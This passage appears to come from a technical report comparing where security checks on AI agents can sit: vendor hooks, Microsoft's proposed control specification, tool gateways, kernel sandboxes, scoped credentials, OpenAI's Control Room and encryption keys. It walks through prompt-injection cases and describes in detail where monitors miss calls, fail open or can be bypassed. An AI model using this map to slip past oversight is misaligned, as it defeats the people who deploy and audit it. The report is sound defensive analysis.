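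Companies have fairly good protection against employees switching the checks off. In Claude Code, a user's setting to disable all hooks doesn't affect hooks managed by an administrator, which an organisation's owners can set centrally through Anthropic's console. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar requirements for Codex that users cannot override. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, loads "policy hooks" before all others, and installing them requires elevated privileges. These features don't constrain the vendor, whose software reads and interprets the settings.

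With the Agents SDK, by contrast, the deployer runs the loop, and the gaps come mostly from the defaults. A check on the user's input runs at the same time as the model unless the developer changes this, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the input fails the check. Input checks also run only for the first agent in a chain, and tool checks do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the SDK's built-in shell. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect and, for security work, to refuse the action if a review times out. A separate OpenAI library of ready-made checks has the opposite default. If a check fails to run, the program continues as though the check had found nothing. OpenAI calls this the "fail-safe" mode, although in access control the term usually means refusing when in doubt.

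Both vendors acknowledge limits in their hooks. OpenAI calls the Codex hook that runs before a tool call "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI relies on a sandbox to define what the agent can reach. Anthropic calls one of the filters that select which commands reach a hook "best-effort", and recommends the product's permission system for a hard allow or deny. This is sensible engineering advice, but an independent tool maker has no part in the permission system, which may well be the more reliable mechanism.

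### Microsoft's proposed common contract

Each product has its own events, fields and verdicts, so a company that uses several has to write the same rule several times. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), published in June 2026 with open-source code, proposes one form for all the products. Microsoft argues that ordinary access control cannot express the rules agents need. In its example, a credential for the chat service Slack is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary and dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The right decision depends on what has happened so far, as in Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

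ACS defines eight interception points:

- when the agent starts
- when the user's input arrives
- before a call to the model
- after a call to the model
- before a tool call
- after a tool call
- before the final response leaves the agent
- when the agent shuts down

Copilot Studio's threat detection runs only before a tool call. A check after the call also matters, because it lets a policy inspect what the tool returned, such as a supplier's email with hidden instructions, before the text reaches the model.

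At each interception point, the *host* (the program that runs the agent) passes ACS a snapshot of the current state. ACS converts this into a standard record containing the interception point, the item being judged, the snapshot, any evidence from classifiers or other services, and the tool's security labels. A policy engine evaluates the record and returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate", and the host applies the verdict. In Microsoft's worked example, which is close to our firm's rule, one policy forbids an agent to email outside recipients, and a Python host and a JavaScript host both get "deny" for the same message.

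The contract is fail-closed, meaning that an action should not go ahead if the policy, the evidence or the processing of the verdict fails. That is stricter than the default in Copilot Studio or any of the three coding agents. If vendors adopted it, a crashed policy script would no longer let every action through.

ACS refuses when its own check fails, but this doesn't protect against mistakes by the host. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so the host must include in the snapshot everything the policy needs to know about the session, including earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of data the agent has read. If the host leaves out that the agent opened the customer folder, the engine applies the policy correctly to incomplete facts and returns "allow", with no error to trigger a refusal. There is also no error if the host never calls ACS at a given point, or runs the tool after receiving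 "deny". Microsoft's conformance tests confirm that implementations in different languages return the same verdict for the same snapshot, but they don't test what a host does with that verdict.

Like the OASIS standard, ACS mostly leaves open how the decision point can trust the enforcement point. Microsoft wants the controls to follow an agent that moves "from a local script to a hosted runtime", but in such a move the policy file can stay the same while another company gains control of the snapshot and the enforcement.

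### Six things the overseer takes on trust

An overseer that relies on a hook in someone else's runtime assumes that the hook covers every path to an action, the context it receives is complete and true, the runtime enforces its verdict, the log is complete, updates don't change any of this, and its access will continue. Whether it would detect a failure depends a lot on who or what caused it.

A compromised agent, such as one that has followed a hidden instruction, can choose its actions and words but normally can't rewrite the runtime. A careless vendor has a bug or gap that it doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Its software usually treats a test call like any other, so tests can find the problem. A dishonest vendor knows of the failure and hides it, and could send test calls to the hook while letting other calls bypass it. The vendors themselves publish most of the gaps described above,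 which is evidence against dishonesty, but a regulator can't assume they are honest.

Cursor's hooks do not cover every path. Cursor states that its cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and that hooks do not run until the agent can write. This makes no difference for a rule against changing files. But under Schneider's rule against sending after reading, a monitor that misses a read in those early turns may later approve a message it should refuse. A hook might recover the earlier reads from the session transcript, if the transcript exists and includes them.

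An overseer can learn of a gap like this one from the documentation, but needs a second source to find an undocumented one. If the firm runs its own mail server, it can look there for emails that match no request to its policy service. This check works whether the vendor was careless or dishonest, but it can't be used when an agent reads a file on the vendor's machines, because that leaves no trace outside them. A compromised agent may use a gap that already exists, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that normal operation seldom reveals such paths.

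**The context is complete and true.** A compromised agent can directly influence some of the context. Copilot Studio may include the agent's explanation of why it chose a tool, and Cursor passes on a message from the agent. A policy service that gives weight to either is partly relying on the agent it is supposed to check. It should base its verdict on the tool, the arguments and the earlier outputs, and take into account that an attacker may have written some of those outputs.

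The arguments that an overseer sees must also be the ones that the runtime finally uses. Anthropic addresses this problem on its own side in Claude Code's auto mode, where its server reviews the calls that the model proposes and a deployer's hook may then rewrite one. Anthropic says that Claude Code can deny the rewritten call because the server reviewed "the input Claude wrote, not the input your hook returned". An overseer needs the same assurance that the calls it approves are the ones that run. It can easily find a missing field by comparing a request with the published format. A false value is much harder to find, because a plausible recipient address looks the same whether or not it is the real one. Again, only an independent record, such as the mail server's, would show the difference.

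An outside service can't directly confirm that Copilot Studio's runtime obeys its verdicts. The interface has one function to test the connection and another to judge a tool call, and neither reports what the agent did afterwards. The service can sometimes detect a failure, because requests may include the outputs of earlier tools. If the output of a blocked call appears in a later request, that suggests the block failed. The coding agents are easier to check because they have hooks that run after a tool as well as before it. In Codex, both events carry the same call identifier, so the service can search for calls that it refused but that ran anyway.

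This would catch many bugs, but both messages come from the runtime. A dishonest vendor can leave out the second one, and a runtime that fails to call the hooks sends neither. *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, an August 2026 post on Cursor's forum, appears to describe a runtime that didn't call its hooks. The user had set up hooks on Windows to keep the agent out of a certain folder, with the fail-closed option switched on, but the agent read the files anyway. When the user ran the hook's command by hand with a realistic request, it correctly returned "deny". The report is one person's unconfirmed account of one version, but a fail-closed option does take effect only if the runtime tries to call the hook. The user found the failure through a deliberate test, which any deployer can repeat.

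The policy service's log can be incomplete or misleading. The service can log only the requests that reach it, so a missed check leaves no entry. A late "deny" is worse, because the service logs a refusal for an action that Copilot Studio, on its default setting, has already allowed. The service can measure its own processing time but not how long the agent waited, so its log doesn't show whether an answer that took 0.95 seconds to prepare arrived in time.

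The vendor's log might fill these gaps, but overseers can't always rely on it. OpenAI gives Codex hooks the path to a transcript but warns that its format may change. Cursor users may have transcripts disabled. GitHub's cloud agent discards files that a hook writes, and a firewall limits which outside services the hook can contact, so an overseer needs the vendor's cooperation even to export its own record. If the vendor is careless, the overseer can compare the two logs and investigate any mismatch. But matching logs prove little if the vendor is dishonest, because both come from the runtime and the vendor controls what it reports.

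Updates can change how a vendor's hooks behave, as they did in Codex within a few months. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation described hooks as experimental and had users switch them on. In May 2026, OpenAI described them as on by default, and Codex skipped any hook that a deployer had marked as asynchronous. Daniel Vaughan's *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) reports that since version 0.148.0 in August, Codex runs such hooks in the background and silently ignores any decision they return. The same line in a configuration file therefore now runs a hook that it used to disable, but the hook still cannot block anything. Vaughan also writes that hooks are off by default, which contradicts OpenAI's account from May, so a deployer would have to test its own installation to know whether they are on.

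Updates also close gaps. Claude Code has a second tool that can start shell commands, and since version 2.1.314, hooks set to watch the main shell tool also run on those commands. In older versions they did not, and nothing in a company's configuration showed the gap.

How soon an overseer notices a runtime update depends on where the runtime sits. Cursor includes its version number in every hook request, so a policy service can rerun its tests whenever the number changes. Copilot Studio's requests include a version for the interface and may include one for the customer's agent, but they don't include one for Microsoft's runtime. Microsoft also asks security firms to track new interface versions without rejecting requests because of them. This avoids needless outages, but it keeps a cautious firm from withholding approvals until it has examined a new version. An update can strengthen or weaken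 protection against a compromised agent. A dishonest vendor could use an update to weaken a check for only some customers, and regular tests by the other customers would not reveal it.

An outside tool can see and stop actions only while it stays connected. A customer's administrator can disconnect an outside service from Copilot Studio at any time by clearing one checkbox. A deployer will want that power, but it is a weakness for an auditor or regulator, who may be there to check the deployer. The vendor can also withdraw the interface or change its terms. People also switch off checks that get in their way. Daniel Vaughan's *Hook Gotchas* (2026) describes a hook that runs a full test suite after every tool call, which turns a five-minute session into three hours. The team disables its hooks "temporarily" and never turns them back on.

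A complete cut-off is the easiest of the six failures to notice, but it can be mistaken for an idle agent, because requests stop arriving in both cases. Copilot Studio tests the connection when a customer sets up the service, and Microsoft describes no regular signal afterwards that the link is still live. A deployer can detect a cut-off by having an agent attempt a harmless forbidden action every hour and raising an alarm if the service receives no request. An outside auditor needs the deployer's permission to run this test, and if the deployer cleared the checkbox, the auditor may not find out until the next annual review.

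## Where else can the check be placed, and what is lost by moving it?

The forbidden email has to pass other points besides the vendor's hook. After the runtime executes the call, the request may go through a gateway to the mail tool, the operating system turns it into network traffic, and a mail server accepts or rejects the message. Errico compares four designs for a check by what the deployer must control to use each.

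| | Code inside the runtime | Gateway to the tools | Operating-system kernel | Vendor's hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the deployer controls | The agent's code | The network | The host computer | Policy only |
| Resistance to bypass | Medium | High | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
| Grasp of what an action means | Very high | High | Low | Depends on the vendor |
| Knowledge of the session | Full | Limited | None | Depends on the vendor |
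| Works with vendor-hosted agents | No | No | No | Yes, if the vendor cooperates |

The ratings are Errico's judgements, not measurements. "Policy only" means the firm writes the rules and needs the vendor's cooperation for everything else. If the vendor offers no hook, Errico advises deployers to push for one and meanwhile to put checks on the tools they own. The specification covers this fallback in only a few lines, but it is the only option for a vendor-hosted agent in which blocking does not depend on the vendor's code.

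### Code inside the runtime

A deployer that writes its own runtime can wrap every tool in a check that can use the employee's original request, the conversation, the agent's memory and sometimes the model's reasoning. In the email example, the check could take into account that the employee asked about delivery volumes and that the agent has just opened the customer list.

Errico suggests turning this comparison into a number. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, converts the original request *r*₀ and the proposed action *a*ₙ. The distance between them is

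d(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ))

A growing distance suggests that the agent has drifted from its task. In Errico's example, a user asks an agent to prepare for a customer meeting. The agent finds a competitor's prices in an email and, through a series of plausible steps, ends up reading confidential strategy documents. The measure would probably miss our firm's email, because "answer the supplier" and "email the supplier" are close in meaning whatever the attachment is, so the firm would still need its explicit rule about customer files.

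Checks inside the runtime miss every path that nobody wrapped, such as a call to a tool that a developer added later. A bug or malicious code in the same program can also bypass the checks by calling a tool directly. If the policy service is down, the deployer's own code determines whether the action proceeds. Errico recommends refusing the action in that case.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a check of this kind built for 14 agent frameworks. Adding one line of code to a program modifies the libraries it uses to call the model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library holds the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service. The service extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, and applies the deployer's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

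AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its researchers' tests and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks came from documented techniques, and AEGIS's patterns presumably did too, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would block new attacks. AEGIS also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, if the errors were independent, a task with 200 calls would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. But all six were database queries with an "OR" condition, so an agent that only handles email might trigger none.

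The service that decides whether to allow a call is separate from the agent, but the code that intercepts the call is still inside the runtime. Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the modified library. If the agent writes a script that emails the customer list, AEGIS may inspect the command that starts the script, but not the email the script sends. On a vendor's servers, the firm cannot modify the libraries.

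### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a proxy that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. The deployer only has to change the address the runtime connects to. The gateway receives the structured call, including the recipient and usually the attachment or a link to it, so it can apply the firm's rule about outside addresses. If the network offers no other route to the mail tool, a bug in the runtime cannot bypass the check. If the gateway breaks down, the email doesn't go out.

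A gateway misses whatever doesn't use the tool protocol, such as direct web requests, local file access and shell commands. It also lacks the user's original request unless someone supplies it, so Errico recommends passing the request to the gateway when the session starts. The gateway then depends on the runtime for some of its information, but not for enforcement.

Errico's table rules out gateways for vendor-hosted agents because the deploying firm doesn't control the vendor's network. That is a little too strict, because the firm can put a gateway in front of its own server if the vendor's service calls a mail tool there. The gateway will cover the firm's tools, but not a mail connector that the vendor runs.

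Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a gateway called the Agentic Reference Monitor, or ARM (a different project from Errico's AARM). It runs as a separate process and reaches its decisions without a language model. ARM keeps a graph of which tool outputs fed into which later calls, and gives each piece of data a trust level, τ. A call *c* is only as trustworthy as the least trusted data behind it:

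MinTrust(*c*) = min τ(*u*), over all data *u* from which *c* derives

ARM refuses the call if this value is below a threshold. It also tracks what a refusal reveals to the agent. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction to read a protected password file, and ARM refuses the agent's call. The agent can then email the attacker that the file exists, even though it received no protected data. ARM therefore links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call too.

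Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks, each designed so that catching it required one of ARM's features. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, while a simpler check of the session's history missed them all. Chinaei gives no false-alarm rate, but there is reason to expect a high one for our firm, because its agent answers suppliers and so bases its replies on messages that outsiders wrote. ARM's default threshold would apparently block an honest reply along with the forbidden one, unless the firm marked suppliers' messages as trusted, which would defeat the purpose of the check. Chinaei says that safely raising the trust level of data after a check is an open problem.

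The refusal rule is also broad. Taken literally, the published procedure blocks the call after a refusal, records that block as another refusal, and so blocks the next call too. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM may flag harmless calls and suggests adjustable time windows. The design also assumes that the deployer routes every tool call through the proxy, which the proxy cannot ensure by itself.

### The operating system and the sandbox

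The kernel, the core of the operating system, opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for every other program. A check in the kernel therefore covers the agent's tools, any scripts the agent writes and its runtime, even if the runtime has a bug. To get past the check, an attacker has to break the kernel or run the agent on another machine.

But the kernel has very little information about what these operations mean. When the agent sends an email, the kernel handles a connection to a mail server and some encrypted data, so the forbidden email and a permitted one can look identical. Errico therefore says that a kernel check cannot meet the specification by itself and should serve as a backstop for fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on contacting a known malicious address.

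Commercial sandboxes use similarly coarse rules. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) describes a sandbox for always-on agents that limits file writes to two directories and asks an operator before the agent contacts an unlisted host. If our firm lists its mail server, the sandbox lets the forbidden email through. If it doesn't, an operator has to approve the connection before the agent can reply to any supplier.

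*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover some of the missing meaning from outside the agent. It runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine. Like Tether, Kairos keeps the agent's file changes in a temporary layer and passes its web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties that may receive that data. The monitor refuses an effect if a rule forbids it. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, including its destination, come from a trusted source and the policy allows its data to go to that destination. It defers everything else.

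While a deferred effect waits, the agent can continue working on a private copy of the files or with a stand-in reply. Before the effect becomes irreversible, a second language model decides whether to release it, based on the user's task and the record of what has happened since. An edit automaton buffers actions in the same way, but here the model that decides on their release can make mistakes. The second model can review only effects that the policy deferred, and if its answer is unreadable, the monitor refuses the effect.

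Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that follows a setup guide and installs a script that runs at every commit. Many legitimate projects have such scripts, so neither allowing nor denying it immediately is a good answer. Kairos holds the script in the temporary layer. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider. The policy blocks this, and the second model then discards the script.

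Some actions cannot wait, though. If the agent needs the real answer to a web request, the monitor has to decide before sending it.

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for hidden instructions, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases against an undefended agent and in 2.7% with Kairos. Kairos didn't reduce the share of harmless tasks the agent completed on this benchmark, which was 85.1% with it and 82.7% without. When the researchers made the monitor refuse every action the policy couldn't approve, instead of holding it for review, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The security therefore came from the policy, while holding actions for review let the agent complete more harmless tasks.

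Kairos did less well on harder tests. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often needed the result of an action that Kairos was still holding. Tasks kept 90% of their success rate when they continued past one held action and 62% when they continued past two or more. In a third benchmark, an attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds and succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

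Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, not counting the time the second model takes to answer. Calls to that model raised token use by 17.7% on harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

The benchmarks behind the security results simulate their tools, so there was no real boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that gave Kairos each tool's name and arguments. In real use, Kairos would receive only file operations and web requests. The scores therefore don't show how much protection would remain with this more limited information, and they say no existing benchmark can measure it.

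The difference could matter for our firm's email. Kairos recognises sensitive data by matching text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. Mail programs normally encode attachments, so an attached customer list would probably not match unless the monitor decoded it first.

Kairos needs no cooperation from the vendor and works on an agent whose code the deployer cannot read, so it suits a vendor's coding agent running on the firm's own machines. But it treats the model provider as part of the protected area and always allows traffic to that provider. The agent can therefore send the customer list to the vendor in its working context, and the vendor's servers can then use the list in a web search that never crosses the monitored boundary.

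Isolation can also fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### Credentials that the deployer issues

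The email cannot reach the supplier unless a mail server accepts it. If the firm owns that server, the firm can require a credential, proof of who is asking and what they may do. The firm then owns both the decision point and the enforcement point, whatever the vendor's runtime does.

Programs often use a permanent key with broad rights. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes credentials that last only as long as one task. Someone first writes a template for each type of task, listing the data and operations it needs. When a task starts, the system works out the most that the agent may do:

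permissions = template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent service's rights ∩ data owner's policy

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all four sets. An employee who cannot open the payroll file therefore cannot get an agent to open it, even if the template allows it.

An identity broker then issues a token that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The token expires no later than the end of the task. It is tied to a secret key that the agent's harness holds, and each request must include proof that the sender has the key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The model never receives the key. During the task, the agent can ask for fewer rights but never for more.

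Short credential lifetimes greatly reduce exposure. If a nightly job takes ten minutes, replacing its permanent key with a ten-minute token cuts the time the credential is usable from all day to about 0.7% of the day.

Existing internet standards cover both exchanging broad credentials for narrow ones and proving that the requester holds the key. However, the standard proof covers only the web address and type of request, not the contents, so a valid proof doesn't show that anyone approved this recipient or attachment. The firm's mail server has to check those itself.

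Silverlock adds a rule called the Trust Ratchet, under which certain events permanently reduce what the agent may do for the rest of the task. In the worked example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. When the report arrives, the harness withdraws the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, and releases the report to the agent only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One of the ledgers contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the agent when it tries to do this, and the network control blocks it if it tries to connect directly.

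Even the summary is restricted, because the posting tool accepts only a reference to a stored result that contains a status and some totals, with no field for free text. Silverlock presents this design with an example but gives no test results.

If the vendor runs the harness, the vendor controls much of this design, because the harness holds the secret key, withholds the report and rejects the support case. Tying the token to a key protects the firm from someone who steals the token, but not from a vendor that holds both the token and the key.

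The firm can still build a simpler ratchet from its own servers. When the agent requests the customer list, the file server first instructs the mail server to block further emails to outside addresses for that task, and releases the list only after the mail server confirms. This enforces Schneider's rule against sending after reading without relying on the runtime. The firm must own both servers, and both must be able to identify which task a request belongs to. The mail server must also look up the token's current status each time, because a server that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept a withdrawn token until it expires.

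Alternatively, the firm can replace the general email tool with a narrower one. The agent supplies a supplier's ticket number and a few delivery figures, and the firm's software fills in the address and writes the message. A customer list doesn't fit into those fields. But the agent can no longer explain a delay or answer a second question in the same email, so an employee has to.

If the broker breaks down, the agent gets no new tokens and stops, so this kind of control tends to fail closed. A more common failure is probably a token with excessive rights. Errico gives the example of a calendar tool with administrator access to a company's whole Google Workspace, including its email. A hijacked agent can misuse any rights its token grants, and the server will still receive a valid credential.

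Credentials also have no effect on data already inside the vendor's service. Once the runtime has fetched the customer list with a valid token, it still has a copy after the token expires. If employees uploaded the list to the vendor, the runtime can read it without contacting any of the firm's servers.

Credentials also don't restrict the vendor's own tools. A web search on the vendor's servers needs no permission from the firm's broker, and the agent could put customer names into the query. The firm can ask the vendor to switch off the search tool, but then the firm again controls only the policy. The same applies if the agent sends email through the vendor's mail service instead of the firm's.

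Agents that serve several people raise a further problem, which Silverlock considers unsolved. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob is not, and both use the same agent in a shared channel. The agent reads the figures with a token based on Alice's rights and later uses them in an answer to Bob. The file server correctly allowed the read under Alice's rights, but it cannot control what the agent tells Bob.

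### How OpenAI controls its own agents

When OpenAI runs agents for its own work, it is both vendor and deployer, so it has no supplier to distrust, but it still separates the controls from the agents. For persistent agents, which keep running between tasks, it combines trusted control services with the Codex sandbox, automatic review, agent identities and monitoring.

The documentation for OpenClaw, a platform for such agents, gives the reason for this kind of separation. Most harnesses keep the agent's loop, messaging connections, credentials and command shell in one process. Running that process in a virtual machine protects the host computer, but leaves the credentials within reach of a hijacked shell. OpenClaw can instead keep a trusted gateway apart from the untrusted place where commands run, so an attacker who hijacked the shell in our example would find no mail password to steal.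 According to its documentation, OpenAI's Agents SDK adopted the same separation of credentials from execution in 2026.

Not everyone trusts a boundary inside the agent software. OpenClaw quotes a competitor, Hermes Agent, whose security policy treats the operating system as the only security boundary against a hostile model. The two positions are compatible if the gateway runs under a separate user account or on a separate machine, because the operating system then enforces the separation.

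OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping agents in OpenAI's research systems. It tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under study. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in that permission check.

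This check sits between the runtime and the model, which is not one of Errico's four places. It has broad reach, because an agent cannot choose its next step without the model. But it stops the agent rather than a particular action, and it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. Errico writes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute. At 200 per minute, an agent could make more than 100 in 35 seconds.

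If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the model software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. When a customer's hook fails, Codex lets work continue by default. The two products have different purposes, but OpenAI accepts interruptions to its own research that Codex's default avoids for customers.

A deployer can build a similar switch if the agent's requests to the model pass through the deployer's network. NVIDIA's sandbox, for example, sends them through a gateway. When the vendor hosts both the runtime and the model, these requests never leave the vendor's systems.

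### Context against independence

Checks further from the model are generally harder to avoid but have less information about why the agent requested an action. This is only roughly true, because moving a check further away can remove some information and add other information. The firm's mail server has the exact recipient and attachment, which may be more than a hook has if it receives only a link to the file. But the server doesn't have the employee's original request, and the kernel has access to neither the request nor the email details.

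How much this matters depends on the rule. The firm's ban on sending customer files outside applies whatever the employee asked for, so the mail server can enforce it well. But in Errico's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up my test data", and the deletion is legitimate only because of that request. A database that receives only the delete command cannot distinguish it from an attack, so a check inside the runtime has an advantage for rules like this.

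The user's request is better evidence than the agent's explanation. A deployer can collect that request without relying on the runtime if its employees give instructions through the deployer's own software.

Checks inside the runtime can also give the model a useful refusal, such as "this recipient is not allowed, but you may continue with the rest". A kernel returns little more than "permission denied", and Errico warns that an agent may respond by looking for other credentials. However, a check outside the runtime can also give a useful refusal. Kairos sends the agent a notice that identifies the refused action and says the rest of the task still stands. On AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 69.5% of their tasks with Kairos and 59.8% without any defence. Hempel and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the notices, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction often abandons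 the user's task.

Chinaei's password-file attack is a reason to keep such explanations short. If the mail server replies that an attachment "matches the confidential customer list", it reveals to a hijacked agent that the list exists and that this file is a copy of it. The reply "Attachment not allowed" reveals less, but also gives an uncompromised agent less help in correcting a mistake.

The main argument for a check outside the runtime is that it can still work when the runtime fails. Silverlock proposes that the harness and the network enforce policy separately, so that the network can still block a request that the harness wrongly allows because of a bug. The two checks are not fully independent, because they share a policy and a record of what the agent has done. If that record is wrong, both checks can be wrong in the same way, and if it is unavailable, both refuse the request under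 Silverlock's design.

A deployer that runs its own agents can combine the two approaches with little conflict, using a check inside the runtime for rules that depend on the user's request and a gateway, sandbox or mail server as a second barrier. A deployer with a vendor-hosted agent has more reason to want an independent check but fewer places to put one. It can enforce the email rule at its own mail server if the agent has no other way to send messages. It still depends on the vendor's hook for files already stored with the vendor and for searches the vendor runs itself.

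## What do shared-responsibility models, contracts and law assign to each party?

A deployer that cannot move a check off the vendor's machines depends on what the vendor has committed to do. Cloud customers have long been in this position, and their providers publish *shared-responsibility models*, which divide security duties between provider and customer. The AI industry has borrowed the phrase. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers and users. That description doesn't settle who is responsible for the code that should have blocked the forbidden email.

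### How cloud providers draw the line

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. If a customer rents a virtual machine, AWS looks after the buildings, hardware and virtualization software. The customer patches the machine's operating system, looks after its applications and configures the firewall. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, and the customer manages its data and permissions.

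The firewall resembles a vendor's hook in that the customer writes the rules and AWS supplies the firewall that applies them. Cloud customers therefore already rely on an enforcement point they do not own. This is probably easier to accept for a firewall than for an agent runtime, because the firewall can read the network addresses its rules concern, and the customer can test a rule by trying to connect from outside. The rule against sending customer files depends on information the runtime supplies about an attachment.

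The division of security duties depends on the type of service. According to Google Cloud, the customer has most of the duties when it rents infrastructure. On a platform for building applications, the two sides share application-level controls and identity management. With finished software, the provider has most of the duties, and the customer is responsible for its access controls and the data it chooses to store. Microsoft says the customer is always responsible for data, endpoints, accounts and access management.

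Our firm's rule is about data and access, so the firm is clearly responsible for it. These lists are much less clear about who is responsible for the code that applies the rule. Microsoft's version for AI services comes closest to assigning that responsibility. It generally holds whoever performs a task responsible for it, although the provider may offer some controls as settings. On that principle, Microsoft is responsible for making Copilot Studio's runtime drop a blocked call, and the customer is responsible for the setting that determines what happens when the decision on a call arrives late.

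OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides responsibility for agents similarly. A provider that operates the harness is often responsible for securing the service and keeping customers separate from one another. The enterprise still decides who may start an agent, what data the agent may use and which actions need approval. A platform that stores or brokers credentials must protect them and enforce the access it provides, while the enterprise must configure and validate that access. The enterprise also remains responsible for any connector it runs, even when a remote agent calls it. So if the firm refuses emails in its own worker program, it is also responsible for that program's mistakes.

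OpenAI also writes that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". If the runtime sends the email after a "deny", the firm is responsible for the result even though the vendor failed at its task. OpenAI acknowledges that the enterprise may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about the controls it operates.

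Google Cloud criticizes the shared-responsibility model used in cloud computing. It says that customers need an in-depth understanding of every service they use, that most breaches come from misconfiguration, and that providers and customers often cannot neatly divide incident handling. Under its revised model, "shared fate", the provider supplies secure starting configurations, keeps them up to date and gives firm recommendations. Google also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to offer customers cyber-insurance.

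For agents, the useful part of shared fate is the vendor's responsibility for defaults. Under shared responsibility, a vendor can ship a hook that lets late calls through and point to the setting that changes this. Under shared fate, the vendor would ship the stricter setting, or at least recommend it prominently. Despite the name, Google describes better defaults and access to insurance, not a commitment to bear part of its customers' losses.

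### Keys that the provider does not hold

Encryption can give a cloud customer a control that the provider's software cannot override. A storage service encrypts each file with a data key, and a root key encrypts the data key. The service can store the encrypted data key beside the file because nobody can use it without the root key. AWS normally keeps root keys in its own hardware, but AWS's *External key stores* describes an alternative in which the root key stays in a device that the customer owns outside AWS. To open a file, AWS has to send the encrypted data key to a proxy that the customer runs, and the customer can refuse to decrypt it.

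AWS calls this proxy "a kill switch you control". It lets the customer block decryption on machines that AWS owns. A hook's "deny" works only if the vendor's code enforces it, but refusing a key request withholds something AWS needs to decrypt the file, so a bug, timeout or update in AWS's software cannot make the file readable. AWS also encrypts the data with its own key first, so neither side can decrypt it alone.

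The customer's power to refuse covers only stored data. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* states that its comparable product governs only the transition from data at rest to data in use. Once the customer has approved the request, the provider's computers work with the readable file. Services may also keep an unlocked data key in memory, as Amazon S3 can for a few minutes, so a customer that switches off its proxy may have to wait before the refusal takes full effect.

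Google's product adds a reason code to each request. The code might show that the customer's own work needs the data, or that a Google employee is handling a support ticket, and the customer can approve or refuse requests by code. For some customers, a key manager outside Google enforces this policy by itself. *Key Access Justifications* (Valente, 2019), Google's announcement of the product, says that Google cannot decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. Cryptography makes a refusal effective, but customers rely on Google's commitment to protect the integrity of the reasons and must take their accuracy on trust, as a policy service does with a hook's account of a tool call.

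A customer also can't protect itself by refusing every doubtful request. According to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*, a customer that refuses requests coded as its own access, or as routine system operations, makes its service unavailable. It therefore has to approve the codes that a dishonest provider would most likely use to hide a request.

AI vendors now offer customer-managed keys too. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a key that the customer creates with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and that Anthropic uses to encrypt certain stored data. The customer can audit the key's use and revoke Anthropic's access. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API.

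Suppose our firm has stored its customer list with the vendor under such a key. If the firm loses confidence in the vendor, it can withdraw the key, and new sessions can no longer open the list. But the agent normally needs the firm's files to answer suppliers, so the firm leaves the key available. The key then can't control whether the agent sends a supplier one delivery figure from the list or the whole list.

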